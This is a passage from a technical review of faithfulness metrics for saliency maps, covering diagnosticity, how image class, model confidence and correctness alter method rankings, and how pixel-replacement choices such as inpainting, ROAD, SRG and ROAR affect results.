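In that study, changing how the patches were removed solved the problem, so black pixels are another possible cause. They are a more likely cause for Pixel Flipping, whose ranking of the methods changed a great deal when Stassin and colleagues tried other replacement values, than for Selectivity, whose ranking hardly changed.

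Random values may also have an unfair advantage when a metric removes single pixels. Pixel Flipping removed 224 pixels of a photograph at each step, so after a tenth of the steps it had blackened a tenth of the picture. With a random map, those pixels were spread all over the picture, which may confuse the network regardless of which pixels matter. With Grad-CAM's map, they formed one compact area and the rest stayed intact. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient-based maps, which have scattered pixels, usually outperform other maps on faithfulness metrics, and no map is more scattered than random noise. In the transformer study, every map, including the random one, had just one value for each of 49 large patches, so none could gain from being finer than the rest. None of these studies tested this hypothesis, and it fits Selectivity less well because that metric removes patches of 14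 by 14 pixels.

Finally, the studies summarise their results differently. A significance test or a mean over hundreds of images can favour a real method even if random values score better on many of those images. An average rank is a stricter test of the metric because it compares random values with every real method at once.

### Diagnosticity

To find out how often a metric is wrong about a single explanation, we need the share of cases in which it prefers the real one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call this quantity diagnosticity and measure it for text classifiers, where an explanation gives each word a value. If *u* and *v* are two explanations of the same prediction, the diagnosticity of a metric *F* is

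$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that the metric prefers *u*, given that *u* really is more faithful.

The definition requires pairs in which we know which explanation is more faithful, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a paradox. So they used pairs in which *u* is very likely to be more faithful. For each pair, they chose a text at random, explained it with a randomly chosen method to get *u*, and gave every word a random value to get the other explanation.

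They also work out how much damage the wrong pairs can do. Let ε be the share of pairs in which the real explanation is not the more faithful one, and let *q* be the probability that the metric prefers it anyway. The measured rate is then

$$D_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,D + \varepsilon\, q$$

Because *D* and *q* are both between 0 and 1, the measured rate differs from the true diagnosticity by at most ε. If the measured rate is 0.75 and a fifth of the pairs are wrong, the true value is between 0.69 and 0.94. Chan and colleagues can't measure ε, but they assume it is small because real methods, unlike random values, depend on the model.

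They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two classifiers (the transformer BERT and a small convolutional network). The table gives diagnosticity averaged over the datasets.

| Metric | What it records | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability after removing the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
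| Sufficiency | Drop in probability when only the top words remain | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between importance and probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Correlation between importance and probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

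Most of the last metric's low score comes from ties rather than from random values beating real explanations. Removing a single word seldom changes the predicted class, so the real and random explanations usually both score 0, and a tie doesn't count in favor of the real one. Fraction of tokens has a different weakness. If the classifier gives an empty text the same class as the original, removing words is less likely to change the prediction, however good the explanation is.

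Even comprehensiveness, a metric closely related to deletion, failed to rank the real explanation higher on about a quarter of the texts. That error rate is high for anyone judging a single explanation. Such errors average out over several hundred examples, so the 40 wins in the transformer study are compatible with frequent mistakes on single images.

We can't assume these percentages hold for photographs. The shortest texts averaged about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so a random ordering has a fair chance of putting an important one near the top, while a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. The definition works for images unchanged, and replacing the random values with an edge detector's output would make the test harder.

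Diagnosticity also combines all the saliency methods into one score. A metric could reach 75% by scoring every method above random values on three texts out of four, or by always scoring three of four equally common methods above random values and never the fourth. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes diagnosticity as the ability to separate random explanations from non-random ones. This claims less than the formal definition and is closer to what the procedure measures.

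A better test would use pairs of explanations where we have independent grounds for calling one more faithful. Chan and colleagues suggest using a transparent model, such as a linear regression, from which researchers can derive a faithful explanation directly. But results for simple models may not apply to deep networks, as Tomsett and colleagues found when they tried to construct true maps. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits the complex model, and extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences. In its example, a model correctly outputs that Rihanna is not a researcher because it encodes her occupation as singer. An explanation that gives her another occupation is unfaithful, though not random.

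### Minor and disruptive noise

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) proposes MetaQuantus, a framework that tests how a metric responds to noise. The metric's scores should stay almost the same under minor noise but change under disruptive noise.

These two requirements catch opposite faults. A metric that scored every map 0.5 would meet the first but fail the second. A metric that returned random numbers would react to disruptive noise, but just as much to minor noise.

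Someone still has to decide which noise counts as minor. If a slight change to an image makes the network rely on different pixels, a map's faithfulness may really change, and its score should then change too.

A metric can meet both requirements without depending on the map at all. For example, if the score is just the model's confidence in its prediction, it would barely change under slight noise and would usually fall under severe noise, but it would be the same for every saliency method. Adding a map of random values to the comparison would reveal this fault, because the random map would tie with all the real methods.

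## Which images change the ranking

A property of the images changes the ranking of saliency methods only if it affects some methods' scores more than others'. If every method scored 0.1 higher on photographs of frogs than on other images, adding frog photographs to the test set would raise the average scores without changing the ranking. Researchers have measured how scores change with an image's class, the model's confidence and several other properties, but fewer have checked whether the ranking changes too.

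### Class

Tomsett and colleagues found that every metric's scores depended on the class of the image. Frog images generally scored better than other classes on most-relevant-first AOPC and on single-pixel correlation, but worse on least-relevant-first AOPC.

Both AOPC results mean that the classifier's score fell further for frogs when pixels were removed, which is good when the most relevant pixels go first and bad when the least relevant go first. The network's confidence in frogs may just be easier to disturb. Suppose a method's AOPC on ships is 0.30 when the most relevant pixels go first and 0.10 when the least relevant go first. If the score for frogs falls twice as much at every step, the method gets 0.60 and 0.20 on frogs, although its maps are no better or worse. The AOPC of every other method also doubles, so the ranking stays the same.

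Frogs also did better on single-pixel correlation, which wouldn't change if every change in the score doubled, so fragile predictions can't be the whole explanation. The maps may really be more accurate for frogs. Tomsett and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but suggest that it depends on how the features of each class are structured, how the network represents them and how well the maps capture this. Their result is about scores, so it doesn't show that the best method differs between frogs and ships.

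The satellite images in the study by Yoshikawa and colleagues are clearer evidence that image class can change the ranking. With the same network and metrics, the model's own maps ranked above random values on a sample from all ten classes but below them on a sample from only two.

### Confidence

Tomsett and colleagues' network gave its top class a probability above 0.99 on 59% of the 10,000 test photographs, and a probability of 0.8 or less on only 1,600 of them.

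The choice of images mattered for the two methods that produce negative values, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both methods did worse over the whole test set than a random order of pixels (the average of 100 random orders). On the 1,600 images where the model's predictions were less confident, both did better than random.

If the map is right, removing the most negative pixels first should raise the probability. But a probability of 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, which can barely improve a correct map's result, while any damage to the image still counts against it.

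The log-odds show how this could put a good map below a random one. If *p* is the probability of the class, its log-odds are

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The second formula gives the rate at which the probability changes with the log-odds. This rate is 0.16 at *p* = 0.8 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so the same small change in log-odds changes the probability about 16 times as much on the image the model is less confident about.

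In this invented example, the tester removes pixels in two steps. With the map's order, the log-odds are 2 above their starting value after the first step and 1.5 below it after the second. With the random order, they are 0.5 below the starting value after each step.

| Order | Probability at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.472 | 0.081 |
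| Random | 0.80 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.092 |
| Map | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.012 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.006 |

The map scores better than the random order on the first image and worse on the second, although the log-odds change by the same amounts on both images. If the metric used log-odds instead of probabilities, the map would score better on both. Gevaert and colleagues use the logit as the score, which should reduce this problem because a logit has no upper limit.

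The example assumes that removing strongly negative pixels eventually does more harm than removing random ones. This is plausible because large negative values mark places where the network is sensitive, while many random pixels fall on unimportant background. But other mechanisms are possible, and Tomsett and colleagues conclude only that negative values on high-confidence images contribute to the poor scores.

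They also don't report whether the two methods overtook any other saliency method on the less confident images. Over the whole test set, with the dataset mean as the replacement, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition had the best least-relevant-first scores, DeepSHAP came third and Gradient × Input came last. The only known reversal is therefore between the two methods and the random order. Low confidence may not be the only cause of this reversal. Classification errors may also have contributed, because the network misclassified about 1,400 test photographs and many of these were probably among the 1,600 less confident ones.

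High confidence could also make the ranking less reliable under most-relevant-first removal. Removing enough evidence to lower the log-odds by 3 reduces a probability of 0.9999 only to 0.998, but reduces 0.8 to 0.17. When the model is very confident, good and bad maps would therefore get nearly the same score until a lot of evidence had been removed, and small chance differences could decide their order. If so, alpha should be lower on images classified with high confidence, but Tomsett and colleagues computed it only for all 10,000 images together.

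### Dataset

Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on ImageNet but worse on MNIST. The two methods differed much less on CIFAR-10.

They chose this pair because the two methods had done about equally well against random values on every dataset, but DeepSHAP takes much more computation. The win rates showed a preference that was not visible in the median scores from that earlier test. They reported a win rate only if the difference was significant at *p* < 0.01 in a Wilcoxon test, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

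Even on ImageNet, DeepSHAP wins on only 60 to 80% of the photographs, which corresponds to alphas of only 0.04 to 0.36. A developer who accepted its extra computation would still get the lower-scoring map on the other 20 to 40%.

The images and the network changed together, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The reference images may be part of the cause. A digit on a black background has an obvious blank version to use as a reference, but a photograph doesn't. Averaging over several references, as DeepSHAP does, may therefore help more with photographs, though Gevaert and colleagues did not test this.

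Two of their other datasets, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), allow a better-controlled comparison because the image size and network design were the same for both. Yet DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat random values on every metric only for the house numbers. That difference must come from what the images show or from what each network learned from them.

Stassin and colleagues likewise found that the ranks of their nine methods "vary enormously across datasets and models". They used a ResNet-50 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but networks with the same architecture can learn to rely on different features, and the images also differed greatly in size.

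### How easily the network tells the classes apart

The mosaics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* come closer to isolating one image property, because the same trained network processes all of them. Fresz and colleagues arrange four photographs at random in each mosaic and keep each photograph at its usual 224 by 224 pixels, so the mosaic measures 448 by 448.

They assume that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. This lets them sort the saliency in a map into four sums, using the sizes of the negative values:

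| | On photographs of the target class | On the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive values | True positive (*tp*) | False positive (*fp*) |
| Negative values | False negative (*fn*) | True negative (*tn*) |

Precision is *tp* / (*tp* + *fp*). If the positive values in a map for "tabby" add up to 60 on the two cats and 20 on the two sports cars, the map's precision is 0.75. A map that didn't distinguish between the classes would score about 0.5.

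With ResNet50, rankings by precision were much less consistent on images of classes that look alike. Alpha was 0.88 on cats and sports cars but 0.25 on two similar breeds of mountain dog.

ResNet50 was less accurate on the mosaics whose two classes are easy to tell apart. Its top answer was one of the two breeds on 91% of the mountain dog mosaics, but one of the two classes on only 44.5% of the mosaics of cats and sports cars, perhaps because a picture containing both gives it conflicting evidence. The rankings were least consistent on the mountain dog mosaics, even though the network was correct more often on them.

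The dogs had a different effect on other metrics computed from the same four sums. The next table gives these metrics' alphas for ResNet50 and the four methods that produce negative values: B-cos, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network. The last column shows what each metric reduces to if a map doesn't distinguish between the classes and spreads its total positive saliency *P* and total negative saliency *N* evenly over all four photographs.

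| Metric | Formula | Cats and cars | Mountain dogs | ImageNet | Score of an evenly spread map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *tp* / (*tp* + *fp*) | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | (*tp* + *tn*) / (*tp* + *tn* + *fp* + *fn*) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2*tp* / (2*tp* + *fp* + *fn*) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 2*P* / (3*P* + *N*) |
| Sensitivity | *tp* / (*tp* + *fn*) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 | *P* / (*P* + *N*) |
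| Specificity | *tn* / (*tn* + *fp*) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 | *N* / (*P* + *N*) |

The last column explains most of the pattern. When no method can separate the breeds, precision and accuracy are close to one half for all of them, and small chance differences decide the ranking. Sensitivity and specificity then depend only on the balance between positive and negative values, which is largely a property of the method. B-cos lacks negative values, so it consistently gets a high sensitivity and a specificity near zero. F1 depends partly on this balance, and its alpha lies in between. With VGG11, alpha for sensitivity also rose on the dogs, from 0.59 to 0.72, but alpha for specificity fell from 0.79 to 0.67, so the explanation doesn't fit every case.

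A harder set of images can therefore raise alpha while making the metric less informative. Fresz and colleagues take the generally higher alphas of the metrics that use negative values as a sign of their added benefit. That interpretation seems too favorable for sensitivity and specificity on the mountain dog images.

They raise several objections to the mosaic metrics. A map that marks a single pixel in a photograph of the target class has perfect precision, although it gives the user almost no information. The metrics also can't reveal when a network recognises a class by its background. If all the sports cars stood on the same kind of road and no other class did, a map of the road would score as well as a map of the car. A low score can come from either a faithful map of a poor model or an unfaithful map of a good one.

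### Correct and incorrect answers

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compared their saliency method, VTRACE, with seven others, separately on right and wrong answers. The answers came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that receives an image and a question and writes out its reasoning before answering. VTRACE adds up how much each image patch contributes to the response, both directly and through the words of the reasoning.

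The deletion test blurred the image patches in up to 20 steps, starting with the highest-valued patches, and kept the model's original response fixed. The score at each step was the geometric mean probability of the words and word parts in that response, so when the answer was wrong, the test measured what the model relied on to give it. Rescaling each curve to run from 1 for the intact image to 0 for the fully blurred one made answers with different starting probabilities easier to compare.

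The table gives deletion scores on three question sets. MMStar has questions that require looking at the image, MathVista has mathematical questions about figures, and MMMU has college-level questions. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the eight methods' rankings on right and wrong answers, calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Answers | VTRACE | Second best | Worst | Correlation of the two orders |
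|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Correct | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.459 | 1.00 |
| MMStar | Incorrect | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.477 | |
| MathVista | Correct | 0.297 | 0.345 | 0.440 | 0.98 |
| MathVista | Incorrect | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.483 | |
| MMMU | Correct | 0.359 | 0.400 | 0.470 | 0.95 |
| MMMU | Incorrect | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.541 | |

The methods ranked almost the same on wrong answers as on correct ones, with only one swap of neighbouring methods on MathVista and two on MMMU. But the gaps were smaller on wrong answers. VTRACE's lead over the second-best method shrank from 0.036–0.048 to 0.021–0.023, and the gap between the best and worst methods also narrowed on all three sets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that VTRACE, their method, is more faithful whether or not the answer is correct. The scores support its first place in both cases, but someone who tested only correct answers would overestimate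 its advantage.

Every method had a worse deletion score on wrong answers. But on MathVista and MMMU, all seven existing methods had better insertion scores on wrong answers, and only VTRACE's was slightly worse. These results therefore don't establish that maps of wrong answers are generally less faithful.

These are also mean scores, which can keep the same order even if the rankings on single images become much less consistent. Questions that the model gets wrong probably differ from the others in difficulty and content, so the error itself may not cause the smaller gaps. The result still needs to be checked on image classifiers, because they differ substantially from a model that writes a chain of reasoning.

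### Object size, several objects and medical images

Coarse maps should do worse on small objects, because a cell that covers the object also covers a lot of background. *G-CAME* (2023) evaluates saliency methods for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. It compares its own class-activation method, G-CAME, with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, on a dataset of everyday scenes.

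| Metric | Objects | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maps whose highest value lies in the box | All | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Share of maps whose highest value lies in the box | Tiny | 0.127 | 0.158 |
| Share of the saliency that lies in the box | All | 0.184 | 0.671 |
| Share of the saliency that lies in the box | Tiny | 0.009 | 0.261 |

G-CAME is ahead in every row, so object size changed the gap but not the ranking. Its advantage in the share of saliency inside the box grew from less than four times to 29 times on tiny objects. Part of the fall in both methods' scores comes from the metric, because a uniform map scores 0.5 if the box fills half the picture and 0.01 if it fills a hundredth. Both metrics also measure localization, not faithfulness.

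D-RISE had a different problem with pictures containing several objects. It produced nearly identical maps for two neighbouring traffic lights, so a user couldn't tell which map belonged to which light. *G-CAME* suggests that the grid D-RISE uses to hide parts of the picture may be too coarse, but a much finer grid can leave the detector unable to find anything. This example doesn't show whether deletion or AOPC would also favour G-CAME on crowded pictures, because those metrics measure how the detector responds when pixels are removed, not where the saliency is.

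Medical images can combine several of these difficulties, since a lesion can be small, the classes can look alike and the classifier may be unsure. Gevaert and colleagues name biomedical imaging as an important area for further benchmarks because doctors often want to know which regions of a scan led to a prediction. Poolpol and colleagues have since compared seven methods on three-dimensional breast MRI scans. They varied how they removed regions but not the properties of the scans, so we can't tell from their results whether lesion size or classifier confidence changes the ranking. They warn that a faithful map can still be clinically uninformative if the model relies on a confounder, something that happens to accompany the disease in the data.

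### What a selected test set hides

Many studies test only images that the model classified correctly. Gevaert and colleagues did so with all eight datasets, as did Yoshikawa and colleagues. One sensible reason is that a map of a wrong answer is hard to judge by eye and may highlight strange places even when it is faithful. But a faithfulness metric can be used on wrong answers too, because it only requires an output whose changes can be measured.

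*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* describes the same custom in research on text, and gives the less reassuring reason that saliency methods usually don't perform well on misclassified samples.

If so, leaving these samples out makes the methods look better than they are. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) therefore also tested 100 misclassified texts from each of its datasets, with 400 crowd workers. The random baseline did much worse on these texts than on correctly classified ones, which the paper takes as a sign that they are harder and more ambiguous regardless of the model.

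Selecting confident images can reverse a conclusion. On the 1,600 less confident CIFAR-10 photographs, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP beat a random order under least-relevant-first removal, but the result is the opposite on the whole test set, with the same network and metric.

The average over a whole test set can hide such a split too. The less confident photographs made up 16% of the total. If a method beats the random order by *x* on those and loses to it by *y* on the other 84%, it loses overall whenever

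$$0.16x < 0.84y, \quad \text{that is, whenever } x < 5.25y$$

Even if a saliency method's advantage over random on the uncertain images were five times as large as its disadvantage on the rest, it would still rank below random when averaged over all images.

Keeping only the mosaics on which ResNet50 named one of the classes present would not reliably remove the hard cases. It would keep nine tenths of the mountain dogs, for which precision ranked the methods inconsistently, and discard more than half of the cats and sports cars, for which the ranking was consistent. Fresz and colleagues note that even randomly chosen photographs can introduce bias if they happen to be unusually similar or dissimilar, and suggest building the mosaics several times or making more of them.

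Filtering out misclassified images matters more when the model is wrong more often. For a ResNet20 that classifies at least 90% of its test images correctly, the filter removes at most a tenth of the data. For a model that is right only slightly more than half the time, it removes almost half of the images, including every image for which a user might want to know what misled the model.

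## Unnatural test images: replacement pixels and retrained models

Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, but most faithfulness metrics test them on photographs with some pixels removed. These altered images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set, and a network can respond to them unpredictably. If the score falls, it may be because the network lost evidence it relied on or because the altered image looks unnatural. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), both causes contribute to the falling curve in deletion, and the images look unnatural because altered pixels are isolated among intact ones.

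How much strangeness lowers the score depends on which pixels the tester removes, and therefore on the map, so the effect may not cancel out when we compare methods on the same image. In this invented example, method A marks scattered pixels and method B marks one compact area. For simplicity, we assume the drop in the score is the sum of the two causes.

| Image | Method | Drop from lost evidence | Drop from strangeness | Measured drop (higher is better) |
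|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey street | A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Grey street | B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Colourful market | A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Colourful market | B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Method B is more faithful on both images, because removing its pixels takes away more evidence. The metric ranks it first on the street image, but on the market image method A's scattered holes cause such a large drop that the metric ranks A first. Method A also has the higher mean drop, 0.45 compared with 0.435. The strangeness of the altered images can therefore make rankings vary between images, and even reverse the average ranking, when the true order of the methods is the same on every image.

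The damage varies partly because the same replacement colour changes some images more than others. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a pixel close to the dataset mean hardly changes when the mean replaces it. The replacement would leave obvious grey holes in a red fire engine but would barely show on a grey road.

Replacement pixels can also resemble an object. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes an effect, which Jain and colleagues studied earlier, in which the removed squares make a network more likely to predict a particular class, such as "checkerboard". The score for the original class then falls partly because the score for another class has risen.

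Even a few natural-looking changes may mislead a network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates them from the rest of the picture. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell by far the fastest at first and then leveled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network. Integrated Gradients may have found pixels that are easy to exploit rather than the evidence for the class.

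### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A good replacement has to remove the evidence and leave a natural image, and these two aims conflict.

| Replacement | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | Uses the same average colour everywhere | Hardly changes pixels near that colour, and can leave outlines visible |
| Random colour | Draws a new colour for each pixel | Adds speckle and makes the metric's result random |
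| Blur | Uses the average of the surrounding pixels | May leave much of the evidence in place |
| Neighbour-based filling | Estimates the removed pixels from the intact ones around them | Has little to go on in the middle of a large hole |
| Another photograph | Copies the pixels from a random training image | Combines content from two pictures |
| Diffusion inpainting | Has an image generator paint the missing area | Takes much more computation, and may paint the evidence back in |

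Tomsett and colleagues explain that outlines survive mean replacement because replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean leaves a line of a different contrast in the same place. Random colours destroy the edge more thoroughly, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better on most-relevant-first AOPC with random colours than with the mean. The real method with the best average score was Gradient × Input when pixels were replaced with the dataset mean, and DeepSHAP when they were replaced with random colours. The Gradient method and deep Taylor decomposition were level under mean replacement, but the Gradient method did better of the two with random colours.

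Blücher and colleagues found that copying replacement pixels from another photograph made the network's confidence fall steeply, even though every pixel came from a real image. They attribute this to the conflict between the original and copied content. Diffusion inpainting kept the confidence highest. *IBO* (2024) uses diffusion inpainting for microscope images of tissue, where ordinary replacements also produce out-of-distribution images.

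However, high confidence after inpainting doesn't prove that the test is sound. If half of a dog's face is still visible, the generator may paint the other half back in, restoring the evidence that the tester meant to remove. A map that correctly marked the face would then get a poor deletion score.

The best replacement also depends on the size of the removed patches. Blücher and colleagues found that, for the same total area removed, simple replacements such as the mean did less damage with large patches, while inpainting worked better with small ones. A replacement that suits a coarse Grad-CAM map may therefore work badly for a grainy gradient map.

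### Correlated scores and different rankings

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that versions of a metric that differ only in the replacement pixels generally provide redundant information. They ran eight metrics on ImageNet, replacing pixels with a constant colour, a blur or random values, and correlated the scores from each pair of versions. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.54, for insertion with constant and random values, to 0.92, for superpixel deletion with a constant colour and a blur.

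On CIFAR-10, however, using random colours instead of the dataset mean as replacement pixels changed the order of the methods and cut alpha for most-relevant-first AOPC from 0.37 to 0.13. Both findings can hold because Gevaert and colleagues' correlations compare two versions' scores for one method across images, then average over the methods, while alpha compares the methods with each other on each image.

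In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| Replacement | Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dataset mean | B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Random colour | A | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Random colour | B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Each method's scores rank the four images in the same order with either replacement, so the correlation between the two versions is 1. But method A scores best on all four images with the dataset mean and on only two with random colours, and alpha falls from 1 to −0.17.

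In Tomsett and colleagues' data, scores from the two versions of most-relevant-first AOPC also had correlations of 0.58 to 0.77 for the four real methods, even though the versions ranked those methods differently. So a high correlation between two versions mainly shows that the same images score high on both. To find out whether the replacement pixels affect the choice of method, a tester has to compare the method rankings directly.

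### How the shape of a hole can reveal the class

Another drawback of replacing pixels with a fixed colour is that the location of the replaced pixels can itself carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good map marks the object, so the tester blanks it out. But a network trained on such images can still infer the side from the position of the blank area.

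They describe this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask (which pixels the tester removed) and *x′* the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class that remains in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is the class information in the image beyond what the mask provides. The second is the class information in the mask alone, and the third is the class information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

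If left and right are equally likely, the class carries one bit of information. The first term is 0 because removing the object leaves no other evidence of the class, and the second is 1 because the mask reveals the class. With black replacement pixels, anyone can recover the mask from the altered image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1. The retrained classifier can then be right every time, which makes the map look useless. With a perfectly invisible replacement, the altered image contains no information about the mask, so the third term is 1, the total is 0, and the classifier can only guess.

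To see whether this happens with real photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from one saliency method, it classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified the pixels with the fixed replacement colour almost perfectly.

Their solution is to estimate each removed pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the direct neighbours twice the weight of the diagonal ones:

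$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the formula.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 by how much a classifier's accuracy fell. They did this for both removal orders, with and without retraining the classifier on the altered images. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

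| Rankings compared | Dataset mean | Neighbour-based filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most- and least-relevant-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- and least-relevant-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with the dataset mean, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies was the best of four related methods in one removal order and the worst in the other. When the pixels were filled in from their neighbours instead, the ranking of the four was the same in both orders. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues recommend leaving it out. They call the resulting procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes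 with the older procedure, which used retraining and a fixed colour.

The leak is most convincing as an explanation for retrained networks, because a classifier that never trained on altered images could not have learned which mask shapes go with which classes. But agreement between the removal orders rose almost as much without retraining, so the more natural appearance of the filled images is probably also part of the reason.

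The eight methods were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so the correlations could differ for a more varied selection. Because Rong and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy over the whole test set, their results don't show whether ROAD makes rankings more consistent from image to image.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues varied the test much more widely. They combined five replacements, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000 per image) and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks into 40 set-ups. With each set-up, they ranked six saliency methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. They warn that someone promoting a particular method could choose the set-up in which it did best.

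To compare the set-ups, they removed patches in random order and measured the area under the curve of the original class's score. They call this area the R-OMS score ("reference out-of-model-scope"). It is high if the network still recognises the class in heavily altered images. In the earlier example with regions a, b and c, it is 0.556, the average over the six possible removal orders. Of the four choices they varied, the replacement changed the R-OMS score the most, typically by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

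In set-ups with a low R-OMS score, the random map beat established saliency methods in both removal orders. A low score may also explain why random values did well when Stassin and colleagues blackened single pixels, although they did not use this score to measure how their network responded to random removal.

The R-OMS score also affects how well each removal order separates the methods. With a harsh replacement, the class score collapses within a few removals, whichever pixels go first, so the most-relevant-first curves look alike. With a mild replacement, the class score stays high through many removals, which makes the least-relevant-first curves hard to tell apart. The average distance between the methods' curves correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 for most-relevant-first removal and −0.92 for least-relevant-first.

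Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders into the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the area between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

A higher score is better, and a random map scores 0 on average. (One of their formulas swaps the labels of the two areas, but their definition of SRG is consistent with this one.) The graded map in the three-region example scores 0.767 − 0.333 = 0.433. Relative to the random baseline, the most-relevant-first curve contributes 0.222 of this and the least-relevant-first curve contributes 0.211. When one curve can't separate the methods, the other usually still can.

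With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two orders measured separately against the random baseline.

This makes SRG a good choice for a tester who can't justify one replacement over another. But the seven rankings describe agreement between set-ups over a whole set of photographs, and a method that leads in all 40 set-ups could still lose on many individual images. SRG also gives the same score to a map that finds important pixels well and to one that finds unimportant pixels equally well, which matters if the user needs only one of these.

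Perturbation-based methods have an advantage when they replace pixels the same way as the metric. In a test with inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 when their calculation also used inpainting and 0.40 when it used the mean colour. Both scores beat the best method outside the Shapley family, which scored 0.35, but the choice of replacement could change the ranking of methods with closer scores.

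### Retraining on the altered images

If the images are unfamiliar to the network, another solution is to change the network. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from Hooker and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-valued pixels in each image, for example the top 10%, with the dataset mean.
3. Train a new network with the same design on these altered images and measure its accuracy.
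4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the saliency method is supposed to be. The retrained network was trained on images with grey holes, so a fall in its accuracy should come mostly from the loss of the information in the removed pixels.

Gevaert and colleagues object that the new network can use different parts of the image from those the original classifier used. Suppose the original classifier recognises fire engines only by their red paint. A faithful map marks the paint, and the tester replaces the marked pixels with grey. The new network then learns to recognise fire engines by their ladders, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. A map that marked both the paint and the ladder would score better, although the original classifier never used the ladder.

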